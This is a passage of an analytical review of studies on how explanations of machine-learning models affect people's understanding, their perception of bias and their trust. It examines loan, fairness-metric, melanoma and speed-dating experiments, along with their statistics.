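The most obvious explanation is that people discovered different things about the models, and that understanding raises or lowers trust depending on what they discover. Someone who understood the loan model well would notice that it penalised women, especially after seeing a matched man and woman get different recommendations. Truss and colleagues did not choose their seven models for being biased, and several gave readers little to object to. A forecast of bike rentals doesn't discriminate against anyone, and a heatmap that highlights a plausible fault on a circuit board is a reason to trust the inspection.

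The loan surveys also tested understanding, while the text experiment asked people to rate their own, and the two correlated at only 0.33 in the loan surveys. With such a weak link, both results could occur in the same group of people. If two of the correlations among three variables are known, the third must lie in the range

$$r_{12}\,r_{13} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{13}^2)}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between tested and self-rated understanding (0.33) and $r_{13}$ is the correlation between tested understanding and trust (−0.28). The correlation between self-rated understanding and trust could therefore be anything from almost −1 to +0.81. Trust in the loan model could have been higher among people who felt they understood it, even though it tended to decrease as tested understanding increased. Kaufman and colleagues collected the ratings needed to check this, but their paper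 doesn't report how self-rated understanding related to trust.

The positive link in the text experiment may also come from how people fill in questionnaires. Participants rated their understanding and their trust on the same page, using the same five-point scale. If the text taught nobody anything but made the page look more professional, impressed readers might raise both ratings by a point while other readers changed neither. The analysis would then attribute the whole gain in trust to perceived understanding, although the page's appearance caused it. The published statistics imply that changes in the two ratings correlated at about 0.76, which is high for two separate judgements.

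### Why neither analysis proves causation

Mediation analysis identifies causes only if nothing else links its variables. In the text experiment, the researchers controlled whether a chart had text, so the text's effect on each rating can be interpreted as causal, but they did not control how well people felt they understood. People might trust a model because they feel they understand it, but trust might also make them less inclined to look for gaps in their understanding.

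The loan analysis provides weaker evidence because the study did not assign people to higher or lower levels of comprehension. Much of the variation in comprehension came from the six charts, which also differed in colour, layout and amount of information. A cluttered chart could lower comprehension and hide bias without the lower comprehension causing people to miss the bias. People also differ in ways that affect all three measures. A careful reader may answer more questions correctly, notice more problems and be slower to trust any software.

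Distrust could also lead to perceived bias, since someone who dislikes automated lending may call a model unfair for that reason. The two measures also overlap. A participant who thinks the model should use credit history will probably say both that it lacks a necessary feature, which counts as perceived bias, and that it is inaccurate, which counts as low trust. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that perceived bias accounted for more than half of the variation in trust, but it is hard to tell how much of this is cause and effect and how much comes from measuring the same general opinion of the model twice.

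A stronger test would change the intermediate variable and measure whether trust changes too. Kaufman and colleagues attempted this in two further experiments, one that changed the model's bias and one that changed only how visible the bias was.

### A fairer model

Both experiments used a new chart that combined the features that had seemed most helpful in the earlier surveys, such as a bar for the predicted probability and a coloured table of feature effects. One group saw it with the original biased model. The other saw it with a model that the researchers had trained to give similar approval rates to men and women, and to people above and below the median age. The training method kept the difference between groups below a small limit, $\varepsilon$:

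$$|P(\text{approved} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{approved} \mid \text{group 2})| < \varepsilon$$

The fairer model was almost as accurate as the original, at 79.0% compared with 81.4%. People perceived less bias in it (d = −0.33) and trusted it more (d = 0.44), while comprehension was about the same (d = −0.16). The evidence for these differences in perceived bias and trust is stronger than the evidence that printing feature effects on the chart made a difference. If each of the roughly 75 people per group is counted only once, the p-value is about 0.05 for perceived bias and 0.01 for trust.

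This is the best evidence that people shown a clear explanation can tell a biased model from a fairer one. However, all 19 non-binary participants across the surveys thought the model was discriminatory, whichever version they saw. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a dataset that recorded only two sexes may have made them feel excluded.

The models also differed in ways other than fairness. The original combined many decision trees built in sequence, while the fairer one was a random forest, which averages trees built separately. More importantly, the fairer model may have approved different applicants. The original recommended a loan for only one of the matched man and woman. A model that ignores sex has to treat them alike, so the fairer model must have changed at least one of the two recommendations. The paper doesn't report which applicants the fairer model approved, and the fairness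 constraint doesn't determine this, because a model that approves 2% of both men and women satisfies it as well as one that approves 24% of both.

Approvals matter because people trusted the model more when they expected to benefit from it. Participants in the earlier surveys said the model would probably give them a loan in 52% of the scenarios. Their trust in those scenarios was 3.72 points higher than in the others, compared with an average of about 7.4 points per scenario. In another 34%, they expected a refusal but thought it would be the correct decision, and trust was 1.54 points higher. Scenarios where people held either belief had much higher trust (d = 1.26) and lower perceived bias (d = −0.98) than those where they held neither. These differences are larger than any the researchers produced by changing a chart or a model, but they may partly arise because people who already trust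 a model expect it to treat them well.

Some of the fairer model's advantage could come from extra approvals. The six-chart survey implies that trust scores had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the gain of 0.44 standard deviations equals nearly 10 points. If people expected a loan in one more scenario, their total trust would rise by about 3.7 points. Extra approvals could explain the whole gain only if they changed people's expectations in two or three of the seven scenarios, but one or two extra approvals could explain a good part of it. To rule this out, an experiment could show both groups only applicants for whom the two models make the same recommendation.

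### The same bias, less visible

The other experiment kept the biased model and changed only the chart. One version removed the axes to make the chart as simple as possible, and the other added ceteris-paribus profiles that appeared when people hovered over a feature. People who saw the version with profiles perceived less bias (d = −0.27) and trusted the model more (d = 0.20), but comprehension was almost the same (d = −0.07).

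Both groups saw the same recommendations, so differences in approvals can't explain this result. However, the evidence is weaker, because neither effect is significant when each person is counted once (p of about 0.10 for bias and 0.22 for trust). The extra graphs may also have raised trust directly by making the lender seem more thorough, not only by changing perceived bias.

The effect sizes fit the idea that perceived bias affects trust. In the six-chart survey, trust was about 0.8 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in perceived bias. At that rate, the drop in perceived bias from adding profiles would raise trust by 0.22, close to the 0.20 observed. For the fairer model, the predicted gain is 0.27 and the observed gain was 0.44. The 0.17 difference is about what one extra expected loan would add, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

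The version that hid the bias better contained more information, including profiles with a graph of what the model would have predicted if the applicant's sex had been different. A lender could therefore make a biased model look better without saying anything false. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a direct test of this risk, in which researchers explained a biased model's decisions about bar exam candidates and added correct details, such as accuracy statistics, that didn't help in judging its fairness or usefulness. According to the title, the additions led to unjustified support for the model.

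### Understanding a rule and disagreeing with it

If understanding lowers trust by revealing something objectionable, it should do so outside loan charts too. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people understood rules for making decisions fair and whether they approved of them. The first study had 147 US adults and used demographic parity, presented as a rule that an employer had to follow. If 40% of applicants were women, 40% of job offers had to go to women. Participants answered nine questions about the rule. One question was whether it always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The correct answer is no, which gives people who understand the rule a reason to object to it.

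People who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.02 correct answers, compared with 5.50 for those who agreed (d ≈ 0.7). But some of those who agreed may have had a different rule in mind. Of the 147 participants, 57 said they had answered partly or entirely from their own ideas about the right decision. These 57 scored more than two points lower than those who had used only the rule.

A second study, with 349 people and three further rules, found a much weaker link. The correlation between comprehension and agreement was −0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The test was less reliable for some of the new rules, which may have hidden a stronger link. The correlation also doesn't adjust for education, which may explain the link. People with a university degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished school, and education might also make people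 more critical.

Self-rated understanding was again an unreliable measure of comprehension. It correlated with test scores at 0.39 in the first study and not at all in the second. Saha and colleagues worry that if the people who understand least are also the least likely to object, serious fairness problems could go uncorrected.

*Digital Contact Tracing* (2025) also tested comprehension and measured trust, in this case for a phone app that warns people who have been near someone with an infection. Among 46 people who read an explanation of the app, those who understood it better were no more likely to trust it. With so few people, only a correlation of at least 0.29 in either direction would be significant, so the study could have missed one as strong as the −0.28 in the loan surveys.

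Across AI research as a whole, explanations tend to go with slightly higher trust. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Chance does not explain 78% of the variation between studies, and their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation is between about zero and 0.4 in most studies.

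This average doesn't conflict with the loan surveys, because explainability is a property of the system and doesn't show whether people understood it. Most of the studies also probably used models without an obvious bias. The average is hard to interpret, though, because according to the paper, 30 of the 90 studies assessed trust through qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how each of those could supply a correlation.

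### Does trust match the model's quality?

A rise or fall in average trust is good only if it brings trust closer to the model's actual quality, a match researchers call trust calibration. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, a useful explanation should lead people to trust the better one more. Kaufman and colleagues tested calibration for fairness by comparing a biased and a fairer model, and people's trust shifted in favor of the fairer one. Accuracy is harder to judge from an explanation, because a chart can make a wrong prediction look reasonable.

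*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 418 UK adults' trust in a model matched its accuracy. The model assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases. Each case included the model's prediction, a score for its likely reliability and a map of the image areas that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with how often the model had been right.

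Before the task, some participants saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction. This disclosure had small and inconsistent effects. Compared with seeing no examples, it significantly changed how closely case-by-case trust matched the model's performance in only three of six analyses. It did not significantly change scores on a longer trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for participants' existing attitudes.

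The set of cases seemed to matter much more, explaining about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the information given beforehand added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but the same figures could arise if nobody noticed anything. Suppose a person always gives a trust rating of 70. If the model is right in 11 of their 15 cases (73%), the gap is 3 points, and if it is right in 8 (53%), the gap is 17. The gap then depends entirely on the set of cases, although the rating never changes. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which are the direct measure of whether people responded to the difference in quality.

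Trust also did not become better matched to the model over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because only the researchers knew which predictions were correct. Participants could compare the scores and maps with the photograph, but most knew little about skin cancer. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so asking several questions about trust may reveal little more than asking one.

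In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people compared pairs of responses from a system that looks up documents to answer questions. One response in each pair was objectively better, but people did not always trust it more. Some ignored the explanations when they felt confident in their own knowledge of the topic.

An ideal experiment would vary both the explanation and the model's accuracy, and test what people understood. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, used a loan model that was right about 90% of the time and a deliberately damaged one that was right about 65% of the time, with four levels of explanation. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. But the study had only 15 participants, about four per level, and didn't test comprehension, so it can't show whether explanations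 helped people tell the two models apart.

### Trust ratings and reliance

People's ratings of their trust in an AI system only partly predict how much they rely on it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between rated trust and how often people followed the system's advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. People who trusted the system less were more likely to check the underlying evidence. Low trust led one participant to use the system more carefully rather than ignore it: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

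People's ratings of a system can move in the opposite direction from their reliance on it or their performance with it. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, a chart that exposed gender bias made people rate the model as less fair, yet their own decisions moved closer to the model's. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which people preferred and trusted the decision aid that led them to perform worse. A company that measured only trust ratings would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

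*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) measured reliance directly in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw a prediction from a model that was right about 79% of the time and could revise their estimates. Some also saw a bar chart of the features that mattered most, either to the model overall or to its prediction for that couple. Some learned after each couple whether a second date had taken place.

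Ahn and colleagues measured trust by weight of advice, which is how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Feedback about outcomes increased it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by between 0.09 and 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was significant. Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reliably increase trust, but a small rise in reliance is more likely than none. All four estimates were positive, and roughly pooling the two experiments gives an increase of about 0.13 for each type of chart (p ≈ 0.02 and 0.01). Any effect was modest, as with the visible weights in the apartment study.

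These experiments can't show whether people who understood the charts relied on the model more. The researchers asked participants only how easy the information was to understand, and nobody reported difficulty. Explanations also did not significantly change the accuracy of people's final estimates.

Feedback improved accuracy significantly in only one of the two experiments, despite its larger effect on reliance. It made people's reactions more extreme in both directions. The share of estimates that went past the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Going past the prediction often did no harm, because average error kept falling until people had moved about twice as far as the model suggested, but moving away from it made estimates worse. After following the model had made an estimate less accurate, people relied on it less, and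 their next estimate tended to be worse. Even a good model is sometimes wrong, so one bad outcome is a poor reason to stop using it.

Ahn and colleagues prefer weight of advice to measures of calibration because it separates what people do from how good the model is. If someone follows every recommendation, a calibration measure counts the same behaviour as appropriate when the model is right and as overtrust when it is wrong. But for the same reason, weight of advice can't show whether people relied on the model at the right moments. The researchers recommend that future studies use both.

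People may be better at judging when to rely on a system if they can check its answers themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared people by how well they knew the problem a language model had answered. Those who could solve it themselves did very well with a summary of the model's reasoning and rarely accepted a wrong answer. For people who knew something about the problem but were unsure they could solve it, the same summary was the most harmful type of explanation. They made the best decisions when they saw points for and against the answer.
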